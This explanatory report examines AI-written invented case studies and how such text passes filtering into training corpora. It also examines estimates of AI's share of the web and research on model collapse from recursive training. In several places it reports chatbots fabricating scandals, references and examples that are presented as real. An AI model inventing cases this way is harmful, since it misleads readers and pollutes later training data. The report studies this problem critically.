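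David Juurlink, a Toronto doctor who spent more than a decade disputing the theory behind the case, told the Investigative Journalism Bureau that it led large numbers of mothers to give their babies formula instead of breast milk. He gave no figure, and the fictional baby was only one reason for the warnings. A 2006 Lancet paper had already attributed an infant's death to codeine in breast milk. That paper now carries an expression of concern, and journals have retracted two others that made similar claims. The column made the theory more vivid, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the papers.

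The documented harms from AI-written inventions are mostly lost money, wasted time and damaged reputations. The Australian government paid for a faulty report and got part of its money back. Lawyers have paid fines. KPMG and Deloitte had to clear themselves of scandals that Bard had made up. None of the coverage described here identifies a patient harmed by the bixonimania hoax or a company that bought AI because of a false case study in KPMG's report. Such harm would be hard to detect, because managers who buy the wrong software rarely say publicly which example persuaded them.

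These incidents are also a poor guide to the kinds of case models invent. Suppose models write 1,000 false stories about named organisations and 1,000 about unnamed ones. If people expose 10% of the first group and 0.1% of the second, the public record will contain 100 named cases and one anonymous case. It will look as if models nearly always use real names, when they do so half the time.

The choice of targets distorts the record further. GPTZero found the KPMG report through an automated search for faulty citations, which would have missed a report with invented cases and no endnotes. It has also published investigations of a series of consulting firms, so the list of scandals may be growing partly because there are more searches. Topaz and colleagues avoided most of this problem by checking every reference they could in a fixed collection of papers. A comparable audit of case studies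 would have to start with a random sample of explainers, including those nobody has complained about.

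## How much AI-written text reaches training data

A search engine can put an invented case into a chatbot's answers within days. A model can learn the case in training only if a page containing it ends up in the training corpus, and most web pages never do. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a model the company trained from scratch, gives page counts for most of the steps between the web and the corpus. These counts show what would probably happen to a made-up explainer about a hospital in Leeds and its bells.

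### From a web page to a corpus

| Step | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Crawl the web and extract the text | 1.2 trillion |
| Remove adult, pirated and otherwise blocked pages | 794 billion |
| Remove exact duplicates | 423 billion |
| Remove near-duplicates | 190 billion, including 73.4 billion in English |
| Keep the better English pages on general subjects | 4.6 billion |

Microsoft's crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds, obeys the instructions that site owners leave for crawlers. Its collection of ordinary web pages ended in September 2025, so the corpus can't include an explainer published after that.

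The next program extracts the main text. Microsoft also deletes lines that recur across pages, such as menus and footers, because a model learns little from repeated text. This is another way a hypothetical example can lose its label. If a health blog puts "Patient stories on this site are illustrative" at the bottom of every page, this step would probably delete that sentence and keep the stories.

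Deduplication compares the wording of pages, so it would keep only one of three word-for-word copies of the explainer about the bells. If three writers had retold the story in their own words, it would probably keep all three versions, even though they have only one source.

Quality filtering removes the most text. Microsoft turns each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content and style, and small models use it to score properties such as educational value, writing quality and "factual accuracy and reliability". The company drops the lowest-scoring 70% of English pages, then applies rules about word counts and punctuation. A page that reads like a conspiracy site may get a low accuracy score, but the score can't show whether a hospital in Leeds ever bought bells. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found that public curation pipelines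 select documents by format and don't check whether the content is correct.

Some filters may be more likely to keep text written in the style of chatbots. FineWeb-Edu is a widely used filter that rates how educational a page is. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) found that about 7% of documents would fail this filter as written but pass if reformatted in the style of Wikipedia. Chatbots often write explainers in a similar style, with a definition, headings and an even tone, though the study didn't compare AI-written pages with human ones.

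The last step is mixing, in which developers decide how much of each source to use in training. A page may appear several times or not at all, depending on how heavily they weight its source.

Consulting reports usually circulate as PDFs, which Microsoft processes separately. It collected about 10 billion PDFs, with a cut-off of December 2025, and kept 620 million for further processing. KPMG published *Total Experience* in October 2025, and the report's errors came to light in 2026. Microsoft's corpus could therefore contain the claims about Verbund without the corrections, although nothing shows that Microsoft collected this report. Microsoft also deletes the reference sections of academic PDFs. That would remove the fabricated references that Topaz and colleagues counted in medical papers, but it would leave the sentences that cited them.

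### Common Crawl

Few organisations can crawl a trillion pages themselves, so many start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived public web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 2.74 billion pages per snapshot since 2019, of which 58% had at least 500 characters of main text. The archive excludes pages that require a login and sites that block its crawler, so it misses much of social media.

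Microsoft used Common Crawl alongside its own crawl. It began with about 300 billion archived pages and kept only the latest version of each address, which left about 100 billion. If the Leeds explainer's publisher had corrected the page before the last snapshot, the new version would have replaced the original, though copies on other sites would be unaffected. After all the filters, Common Crawl supplied another 2.8 billion English pages on general subjects.

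Other developers mix and filter training data differently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a starting pool of 245 billion raw pages from commercial providers and a selected part of Common Crawl. The developers found that the usual rules removed a lot of good technical writing, so they separated technical pages early and treated them differently.

Microsoft tries to keep AI-written pages out of its training data. It scores pages with its own AI detector, has people inspect suspicious-looking websites, and removes whole sites that contain a lot of AI text. This should work well against content farms and less well against a single AI-written article on a hospital's website. Microsoft's report is unusually detailed, but it withholds the full list of datasets and suppliers. Its description of the web pipeline gives no error rates for the detector, and a diagram shows a later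 filter for AI content without explaining it.

### Why the estimates differ

Four teams have estimated how much of the web AI writes, and their answers range from 10% to about half. Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl in all languages. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). Dolezal, Alam and colleagues used the Internet Archive to find newly published English websites for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026). Graphite, a search-marketing firm, looked only at English articles.

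| Study | Pages counted | AI-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, any age, August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, any age, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, but only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
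| Graphite | New English articles, 2025 to early 2026 | About half, counting only pages mainly by AI |

Much of the variation comes from the age of the pages. A snapshot of the web includes pages that people wrote long before ChatGPT, so AI's share of all pages is lower than its share of new ones.

The two figures of 35% agree partly by coincidence. Dolezal and colleagues measured what was new in a given month of 2025, while the Pew figure covers everything published over more than three and a half years, including the early months when few people used chatbots. The Pew figure also depends on pages that state their date. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages do, and they aren't a random selection.

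Two studies of English pages in Common Crawl, made a month apart, produced different estimates of the share that was AI-written. Pew found 10%, while Visokay and colleagues found 32.8%. Age can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that Visokay and colleagues used only the main text of each page and excluded pages where it was under 500 characters, whereas Pew used all the text on each page. Visokay and colleagues calculated that without these steps their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but the whole range is above 10%, so some of the difference remains unexplained.

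The estimates also depend on what was counted. Dolezal and colleagues took one page per website, so a site with a single page counted as much as one with thousands, and they judged each page by its longest paragraph. Graphite counted only articles, leaving out pages such as shop listings and contact pages. Explainers are mostly articles, so Graphite's figure is the closest to one for explainers.

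Three of the four teams used detectors from the same company, Pangram. Any blind spot those detectors share would affect all three studies. Pangram also supported Dolezal's and Visokay's teams with credits or a grant, and both teams say the company had no influence on the research.

These figures all cover AI text in general. They include pages like one by a nurse who asked a chatbot to tidy up her account of a real event on her ward, and a detector cannot distinguish her page from one with an invented hospital.

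### How detector errors change a percentage

A detector misses some AI-written pages and wrongly flags some human ones. The share it flags is:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram, their main detector, caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English test texts. It also flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, when AI-written pages were very rare. With those two rates, the formula gives:

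| True share | Flagged share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5% |
| 14% | 14% |
| 30% | 24.9% |
| 50% | 38.5% |

When AI text is rare, false alarms outnumber misses and the raw percentage is too high. When AI text is common, it is too low. At about 14% the two kinds of error happen to cancel. Rearranging the formula turns a raw percentage into an estimate of the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

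The correction can be large. On pages that mix English with another language, Open Pangram's false alarm rate was 28.5%, so if it flagged 30% of such pages, the true AI-written share would be only about 3%.

Correcting for detector errors changes Pew's figure only slightly. Pew set the detector's threshold differently, and the detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it caught 72.5% of AI-written pages, the rate from the other study, the corrected share would rise from 10% to about 13%. Detector errors therefore explain little of the gap between 10% and 32.8%.

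Graphite's detector, Surfer, seems to be more accurate. A summary of the firm's earlier study, *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds*, reports that Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles and missed 0.6% of AI-written ones. Correcting for these errors would lower a raw figure of 50% to 48%. But Graphite measured the miss rate on articles it had generated with GPT-4o, and Surfer may miss more text from other models.

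Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. They used 30 snapshots taken before 2022 to estimate separate false alarm rates for different kinds of page, added a second detector for English, and allowed the error rates to change once after that period. Their 95% interval for August 2026 is 22.9% to 24.4%.

That interval is probably too narrow. When more pages get flagged, either AI is writing more of them or the detector is raising more false alarms, and the flags alone can't show which. The researchers' 23.6% estimate assumes that the false alarm rate changed only once. When they let the rate drift gradually in a small pilot, the estimate at the end of the series fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed.

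In the most recent snapshots, the second detector, Binoculars, flagged only 8% to 13% of the English pages that Open Pangram flagged, so it was little help as the independent check it was meant to provide. All four teams found an overall rise, which makes the rise hard to doubt, but the estimate of the exact level in 2026 depends heavily on how a single detector behaves.

### Central and peripheral websites

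AI-written pages are most common on websites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six groups by PageRank, a measure of how many sites link to a site and how well linked those sites are. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the European Union, contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom group. The two lowest groups, which include businesses such as a French roofing contractor and a dog-walking service in Louisville, have about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the growth since 2021.

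The type of site mattered as well. The share was 29.5% for addresses ending in .com, but only about 6% for .edu and .gov.

An invented case may last longer on an obscure site, such as a roofer's blog, because the site has few readers to challenge it. Filters that favour well-linked sites would exclude many such pages. Microsoft's general pipeline, however, scores pages on their text, so a well-written page with no links to it could still pass.

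Models train on words, and AI's share of the words on the web may be higher than its share of the pages, because longer pages contained AI text more often. About 30% of pages with 300 words or more contained it, twice the share among pages with fewer than 150. But the researchers assumed that their detectors work equally well at every length, and detectors usually do worse on short texts.

### A test of factual accuracy

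Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web is getting less accurate, as it should be if AI-written pages often contain invented cases. They found no sign of this, but their test could hardly have detected invented cases.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to extract up to five checkable claims, such as dates and statistics, from up to 6,000 characters of each website's text, leaving out opinions and vague statements. Fifty people recruited online then searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or subject to conflicting evidence. For each month, the researchers compared the share of refuted claims with the amount of AI text in that month's sample. Months with more AI text tended to have a slightly smaller share of refuted claims, but the correlation was weak enough that it could easily be chance (−0.19, p = 0.27).

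The sample was small. Each person checked five articles, and The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* gives the total as roughly 250 websites. Over 33 months, that averages seven or eight websites and at most 38 claims a month.

Even if false claims were twice as common on AI-written pages as on human-written ones, this test would probably have missed it. Suppose 5% of claims on human-written pages are false and 10% on AI-written ones, and that AI's share of new pages rises steadily from zero to 35%. The overall share of false claims would then rise from 5% to 6.75%. With 38 claims a month, chance alone would typically move the monthly figure by nearly four percentage points. The expected correlation would be about 0.13, but with 33 months of data it would have to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant.

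The checks were also quick. People spent an average of 41 minutes checking five articles, which is less than two minutes a claim if each article supplied five claims. HalluHard's annotators took about five minutes a claim.

The study's design is weakest on the cases that are hardest to refute. GPT-4o-mini could have rejected "A mid-sized hospital fitted a bell to every gel dispenser" as vague before a human checker saw it. If the claim got through, a careful checker would have marked it as lacking enough evidence, and the study would not have counted it as an error because it counted only refuted claims. Dolezal acknowledged this gap when he told the news site 404 Media, as quoted by The Decoder, that AI could be "quietly increasing the volume of unverifiable claims".

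The team could take a first look at that with its own data by counting how many claims lacked enough evidence on the AI-written websites and on the human-written ones, instead of comparing months. With about 250 websites, the answer would still be rough, but it would address the right question.

### Textbooks written by models

Developers deliberately add some AI-written explainers to training corpora. Microsoft trained its phi models, which first appeared in 2023, partly on textbooks that other language models had written. Cosmopedia, from the AI company Hugging Face, is a public collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories generated by the model Mixtral.

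Textbooks need examples, and a model asked to write one may invent them for the same reasons a chatbot does. Cosmopedia's description labels the whole collection as synthetic, but models are trained only on the text of each document. Unless that text introduces an invented character with a phrase such as "imagine a ward sister called Maria", nothing marks her as fictional.

It isn't clear how often the textbooks' case studies are labelled as invented. Cosmopedia is public, so a researcher could sample a few hundred of its documents that contain a case study and count how many present it as invented. Outsiders can't do the same for the original phi textbooks because Microsoft has not released them.

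Recent developers have taken very different approaches to synthetic text:

| Developer or model | Synthetic text in pretraining |
|---|---|
| Microsoft AI, MAI-Thinking-1 | None by design |
| IMU-1, a small model from 2026 | Cosmopedia's second version, after filtering |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron-CC corpus | About 2 trillion tokens |

*IMU-1* (2026) describes filtering both ordinary web pages and synthetic textbooks with FineWeb-Edu, which scores each document from 0 to 5 for educational quality, not factual accuracy. In the first stage of training, web pages had to score above 2.75 and textbooks above 2.0. The gap was wider in the second stage, when the thresholds were 3.2 and 2.3. The synthetic textbooks, which are more likely to contain invented examples, therefore faced a lower threshold in both stages.

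NVIDIA built its corpus by filtering Common Crawl and adding synthetic text. At 1,000 tokens per document, 2 trillion synthetic tokens would be 2 billion documents. The number that might contain a new fabrication depends on how the text was generated. A model that rewrites an existing page can keep to the facts on it, while a model that writes a chapter from a title has to supply its own examples and may invent them.

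### An illustrative calculation

Nobody has published a count of fabricated case studies in a training corpus. A rough calculation shows what such a count would depend on:

pages with a fabricated case = pages in the corpus × share written by AI × share of those with a case presented as real × share of those cases that are fabricated

Microsoft's two collections of general English pages give the first number, 4.6 + 2.8 = 7.4 billion. The second is AI's share after filtering, which may be very different from its share of the web:

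AI share after filtering = a × k ÷ (a × k + 1 − a)

Here *a* is AI's share before filtering and *k* is how often the filters keep an AI-written page compared with a human-written one. A straight line between Visokay and colleagues' English estimates for January 2025 and August 2026 gives about 23% for September 2025, when Microsoft's collection closed.

| Hypothetical effect of the filters | k | AI share afterwards |
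|---|---|---|
| They keep 1 AI-written page for every 20 they would keep if people had written it | 0.05 | 1.5% |
| They keep AI-written pages half as often | 0.5 | 13% |
| They make no difference | 1 | 23% |
| They keep AI-written pages twice as often | 2 | 37% |

The figure in the last row is possible if a filter selects for tidy, educational prose and no AI detector runs alongside it. Microsoft runs an AI detector, so its figure may be near the top of the table, but the company hasn't published it.

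The remaining inputs below are guesses, and the middle column is no more likely than the other two:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English pages on general subjects | 7.4 billion | 7.4 billion | 7.4 billion | Published |
| Share written by AI after filtering | 1.5% | 13% | 37% | Unknown |
| Share of those with a case presented as real | 2% | 5% | 10% | Unknown |
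| Share of those cases that are fabricated | 5% | 20% | 50% | Unknown |
| **Pages with a fabricated case** | **111,000** | **9.6 million** | **137 million** | **Illustrative** |

The highest result is more than a thousand times the lowest. Even the middle result would be only about one page in 770, and it counts each retelling of the same made-up case separately. The calculation leaves out PDFs, books, other languages and synthetic textbooks, as well as cases that people made up without AI.

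The share of text written by AI after filtering contributes the most uncertainty, a factor of about 25. Developers could reduce that uncertainty by publishing how many AI-written pages pass their filters. Researchers could estimate the other two unknowns without developers' cooperation, using a sample of AI-written explainers from a public corpus.

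## Whether training on AI-written text degrades models

AI-written pages that get past the filters become training data for new models, which then write more pages. Model collapse is the loss of quality or diversity that can follow when this loop repeats. The same basic effect appears outside language, such as when someone fits a bell curve to data, draws samples from it, fits a new curve to those samples, and repeats the process.

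### Copying a bell curve

Suppose a researcher records how much hand gel 100 hospitals use and fits a bell curve to the figures. She then draws 100 artificial figures from that curve, fits a new curve to them and repeats the process without collecting any more real data. Each round is called a generation.

The width of the curve depends on the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If she calculates it by dividing by the number of hospitals, n, then:

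expected variance in the next generation = variance now × (n − 1) ÷ n

The variance shrinks because she measures distances from the sample's own mean, which is closer to the sampled points overall than the true mean is. With 100 hospitals, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% remains after 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still falls to zero in the long run with probability 1. The average stays constant because the variance grows enormously in a few runs while it shrinks in most. With 100 hospitals, half of the runs lose at least about 64% of their variance within 100 generations.

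Larger samples slow the process. If each generation estimates the variance by dividing by the sample size, n, about 37% of the original variance remains on average after n generations, so a million hospitals would take a million generations to narrow as much. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found a similar dependence on sample size and concluded that forgetting takes a long time, at least in simple models like this one.

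### How rare cases disappear

Rare items can vanish much sooner. If an item makes up a share p of a corpus, a random sample of n items misses it with probability:

chance of losing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 case studies, and each new corpus is a random sample of 10,000 from the one before, with repeats allowed. The last column below uses a recursion from Suresh and colleagues.

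| Times the case appears at first | Lost after one generation | Lost after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | Less than 0.01% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost never | Almost never |

A case that drops out of the training data can't return unless somebody adds it from outside. A hospital trial reported only once will therefore probably disappear within ten generations, while Semmelweis, who is mentioned hundreds of times, will remain.

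In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained a very simple language model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and then repeatedly on its own output. After 12 generations, the training text contained only a fifth of the rarer words in the original. Random sampling alone accounted for the share of rare words in every generation to within three percentage points, so the model lost them by chance rather than through a flaw in how it learned.

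### Nine generations of Wikipedia

In their *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model. They took OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model then read each block of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial collection as large as the original. The researchers fine-tuned the next model on that collection and continued to the ninth generation, in five separate runs.

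They measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. The first model scored 34, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 34 equally likely tokens. When the researchers kept none of the original text, later models scored 20 to 28 points worse. When they kept a random 10% of it in every generation, the models got only slightly worse. The second group also trained for twice as many passes over the data, so the original text may not account for all of the difference.

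The paper's best-known example begins with a passage about medieval church towers. The ninth-generation model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The first model's continuation is more relevant to case studies. That model had trained only on real text, yet it described an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century". Nine generations of training on AI-written Wikipedia text turned a plausible error into an obvious one. If this kind of degradation were the main danger, invented cases would become easier to spot.

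The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so favours common phrases. This may have sped up the decline. When they penalised repetition to test whether it was to blame, the later models did even worse.

### Keeping the old data

In the harsher version of that experiment, each generation's text replaced all the earlier text. But on the web, new pages appear alongside old ones, and developers can keep the text they already have.

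In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of training models on AI-written text. They first trained small models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the old stories or was added to all the earlier ones. The researchers trained a new model on the result and repeated the process.

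When the new stories replaced the old, each generation predicted the original kind of story less well. When they accumulated, the models did as well as before or slightly better. This wasn't only because the second group had more data. In a further test, the researchers gave the replacement group equally large collections of purely synthetic stories, and its models still got worse, though more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories in the first place, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from AI.)

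Keeping the old data also worked for a model that generates the shapes of molecules, but less well for one that generates faces. It prevented a general failure in the face model, but the error still rose slowly, and the later faces no longer seemed to have some unusual details, such as glasses or accessories.

The team also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If E is the first model's error and g is the number of generations, then:

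error with replacement = E × g

error with accumulation = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times its starting value if new data replaces old, but only 1.63 times if the data accumulates. With accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/g of the data by generation g, so its random noise moves the fitted line 1/g as much and adds 1/g² as much to the squared error.

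The starting error is E = σ²d ÷ (n − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of input variables and n is the number of examples in each batch. The proof assumes that the inputs are independent of one another and equally variable, that the noise is normally distributed with the same variance in every generation, and that n is at least d + 2. It also assumes that every batch has the same size and inputs, and that nobody discards the original data.

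Although the error in this example is bounded, it is still 63% higher after 100 generations, when the model has 100 times as much data as at the start. With that much real data, the error would have fallen to a hundredth of its starting value or less.

### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied exactly that cost. They also used linear regression, but trained the model once on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. When the number of examples is large compared with the number of inputs, its error is roughly:

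error ≈ σ²d ÷ n + s²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, s is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the real one. More data reduces the first term but leaves the second unchanged. With σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1 (illustrative values), the errors are:

| Examples | All real | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.02 |
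| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 0.010001 |

Dohmatob and colleagues find that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse when the training set is large. That share makes almost no difference with 10,000 examples, but it makes the error about a hundred times larger with 100 million.

The findings of Dohmatob and colleagues are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, though they sound contradictory. Gerstgrasser's team tested whether error grows without limit over many generations, and found that it levels off if the old data stays. Dohmatob's team asked whether error keeps falling as the corpus grows, and found that it stops falling too early. A model's error can therefore be stable across generations but higher than it would have been with real data.

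In this theory, giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the problem. With plenty of real data, the best weight for them is close to zero, and developers would have to know which examples are synthetic to apply it.

The theory fits language models less exactly. When Dohmatob and colleagues mixed AI-written children's stories into the training data of a GPT-2 model, the model improved more slowly as data was added. They predicted a plateau but did not observe one. They also define synthetic data broadly, as any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. A page of rumours written by a person would count, so every web corpus has always been partly synthetic in this sense. Whether a page does harm depends on c², and a carefully checked AI-written page could have a lower c² than a careless human one.

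### Eight meanings of collapse

In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They then estimated which kinds are likely if developers keep collecting better data and adding new text to old.

| What "collapse" means | Their forecast |
|---|---|
| The error rises catastrophically | Unlikely |
| The error rises at all | None given separately |
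| The error grows without limit over generations | Unlikely |
| Variety shrinks towards nothing | None given separately |
| Additional data helps less than it used to | Possible |
| Whole categories blur together or disappear | Some loss, of unknown size |
| Rare items disappear | Some loss, of unknown size |
| The model produces things that the real data would not contain | None given separately |

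The last definition comes closest to covering invented case studies, and it is one of those the researchers give no forecast of their own for.

In one experiment, the error of a model that generates faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues later called it evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

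Schaeffer and colleagues also consider how long total collapse would take in the simplest model, where each generation is a random sample of the last. The expected number of generations until only one item remains is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its initial variety. With all the text on the web, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. Even so, a hospital trial described in only one report can disappear in the first generation.

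Schaeffer and one of his co-authors, Sanmi Koyejo, had also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so their assessment isn't neutral. But anyone can check their main objection, which is that the early experiments threw away data that real developers keep.

### Adding fresh human text

Newer experiments vary the share of human text in each generation. Le repeated the Wikipedia experiment with OPT-125m in five runs of ten generations, but had the model write from scratch instead of continuing human passages. The first model had a perplexity of 47.

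| Fresh human text in each generation | Final perplexity | Rare words remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

When a tenth of the training text was fresh, the damage was much smaller, but even half did not preserve every rare word. Every generation also started again from Meta's original model, which had learned many of those words from other text. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a similar experiment that also started over each time, and variety shrank mildly but steadily through 50 generations.

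Developers may have to keep supplying fresh text indefinitely. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* includes a proof that gradually reducing the share of real data in each generation fails in the long run. In Gerstgrasser's experiment the real share also falls, to 1% after 100 generations, but the error stays bounded. This is probably because Gerstgrasser and colleagues keep all earlier batches, including the first synthetic ones, which are still close to the real data.

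Some fast declines in variety may come from a flaw in the experiment. A language model picks tokens using random numbers, and a researcher who reuses the same random seed in every generation repeats the same sequence of draws. *Break Step* (2026) reports that this alone can make variety fall quickly. With independent draws, all seven model checkpoints that had lost variety under the repeated seed kept it over three generations. This result doesn't show that earlier studies made the same mistake, and three generations are too few to rule out a slow decline.

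In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues describe the experimental evidence as fragmented because researchers use different tools and measures. Most of the models tested are also far smaller than commercial ones.

### Filtering by a verifier

Developers rarely train on raw AI output. They usually filter it first, and the effect depends on what the filter checks.

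Filtering for typical text can do more harm than not filtering at all. Le had OPT-125m generate text and kept the half that the model rated most probable. After ten generations, 5% of the rare words remained, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. In the simpler model trained on Darwin, filtering in favour of rare words saved more of them but also kept the mistakes around them, and predictions of human text got worse faster than with no filter.

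A filter that keeps only plausible case studies might have a similar effect, though none of these experiments tested one. It could easily keep the story about bells in Leeds, which follows a familiar pattern, and reject a true story for being odd.

A verifier checks whether a statement or answer is correct, so it can add information the model lacks. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this for linear regression without assuming a perfect verifier. Filtering synthetic data can improve a model in the short term, but the benefit depends on how much of it there is, how strict the verifier is and whether the verifier is biased. Le, summarising other research, writes that a verifier can raise a model only to the verifier's own level.

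*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which four families of programming models trained on their own programs for five rounds, under several review policies. All of them ended with lower scores on two standard tests than they started with. The reviews affected how far the scores fell, but no policy worked best throughout.

Case studies are probably harder to verify than programs. A computer can run a program and compare its output with the right answer, but verifying the case study about the bells would require records from Leeds.

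### When accuracy fails before fluency

Invented cases are convincing partly because the prose around them is good. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether repeated training on synthetic text can make a model's answers less accurate while they still look competent. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on Wikipedia text of which 25%, 50% or 100% was synthetic. After each round of training, they asked it 100 questions in each of five subjects, including geography and world religions.

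The paper describes three stages. At first the model answers reliably. Then its accuracy falls, though its answers are still well-formed and confident. Finally it stops following instructions and produces nonsense. The second stage began late when 25% of the training text was synthetic, but at 100% it began early and the model went on to the third.

The results for their sample question, about the history of Indian religion, were noisy. Before any training on synthetic text, the model gave a wrong answer, to which it assigned a probability of 77%. With 25% synthetic text, it answered correctly for several generations, with a probability of up to 99%, then returned to the same wrong answer in the eleventh. So the model could be confidently wrong without recursion, and one question isn't enough to show what recursion added.

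In one comparison, perplexity grew to 170, which suggests that the model's "fluency" with ordinary text was declining too, even if it still answered in the right format. Keisha and colleagues also tested a remedy in that comparison, using only Wikipedia text related to world religions. Accuracy in that subject then fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation instead of 0.84, and perplexity reached only 35.

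Developers who rely on the usual tests could miss an early decline in a model. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) describes runs in which standard scores stayed stable while the model was already concentrating probability on fewer next tokens.

The most worrying result comes from medicine. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports that when models were trained on AI-written medical records that no human had checked, rare but dangerous findings, such as a collapsed lung, vanished from the records they wrote. The rate of false reassurance tripled to 40%, and doctors who assessed the records without knowing their origin found them useless after two generations of training. But repeated training on unchecked AI-written medical records is a much harsher setting than training on a web corpus with a mixture of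 sources.

### Why deployed models keep improving

New chatbots are getting better, even at recalling obscure facts, as their rising scores on AA-Omniscience show. This suggests that model collapse is not happening as fast as it did in the harshest experiments.

Some developers, including NVIDIA, deliberately train models on synthetic text, and *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for training a language model entirely on it. A developer can ask a strong model to rewrite a reliable page, keep only the mathematical answers that a program has checked, or use one model's text to train a weaker one, all of which differ from feeding a model its own raw output. Le points out that all the remedies that work bring in information from outside the loop.

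The improvement shows that AI-written text on the web hasn't stopped progress, but the text could still be doing harm that better filters, training methods and models have offset. To isolate the effect, a company would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with AI-written text and one without, and compare them. Existing experiments cover only parts of this. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares many mixtures of web text, rephrased pages and AI-written textbooks at a large scale, but for only one round of training. Most studies with many rounds use small models.

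A model's average score could also improve while its performance on rare cases gets worse. It might answer more questions about chemistry and law correctly than its predecessor did, but no longer answer correctly about one particular handwashing trial.

### True cases and stock inventions

Most of these studies measure how well a model predicts text, how varied its output is, how many rare items survive or how many questions it answers correctly. None measures whether a model comes to treat a plausible false case as true, and the usual scores might even improve if it did. A thousand invented hospital stories have much the same vocabulary and structure as genuine ones, so training on them could make a model better at predicting real hospital reports. They would also add a thousand invented hospitals and gadgets, which would look like variety.

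One hypothesis is that rare true cases will become rarer while a few stock invented ones become more common. Random sampling alone wouldn't have that effect, because the chance that a sample of n texts misses a case, (1 − p)ⁿ, is the same for true and invented cases that appear equally often. Invented cases would gain on true ones only if something kept adding them, for instance if models tended to make up the same story repeatedly.

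A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that a share f of the case studies in each generation is fresh and true. Models write the rest. In a share m of those they make up the same stock story again, and otherwise they copy cases at random from the previous generation. Then:

stock story's share next = (1 − f) × (m + (1 − m) × its share now)

If m is 2% and the story starts from nothing, the results are:

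| Fresh true cases in each generation | Stock story's share after ten generations | Its eventual share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 100% |
| 10% | 11% | 15% |
| 30% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

All these numbers are made up, but they suggest that a researcher would have to measure the supply of true cases as well as the rate of invention, since the two matter equally.

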